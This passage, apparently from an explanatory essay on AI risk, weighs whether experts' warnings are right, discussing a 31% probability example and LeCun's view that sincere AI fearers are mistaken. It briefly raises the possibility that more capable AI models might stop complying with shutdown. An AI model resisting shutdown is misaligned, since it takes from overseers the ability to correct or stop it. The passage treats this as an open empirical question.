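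None of this makes the warnings true. The 31% in the example depends on a prior and other probabilities that could be quite different, and a 31% chance still means AI probably isn't a serious danger. Honest, independent experts can also be wrong. LeCun has acknowledged that some people who fear AI are sincere, but he still thinks they are mistaken about the technology. Finding out whether he is right requires evidence about AI itself, such as whether models that comply with shutdown today still do so when they are much more capable.
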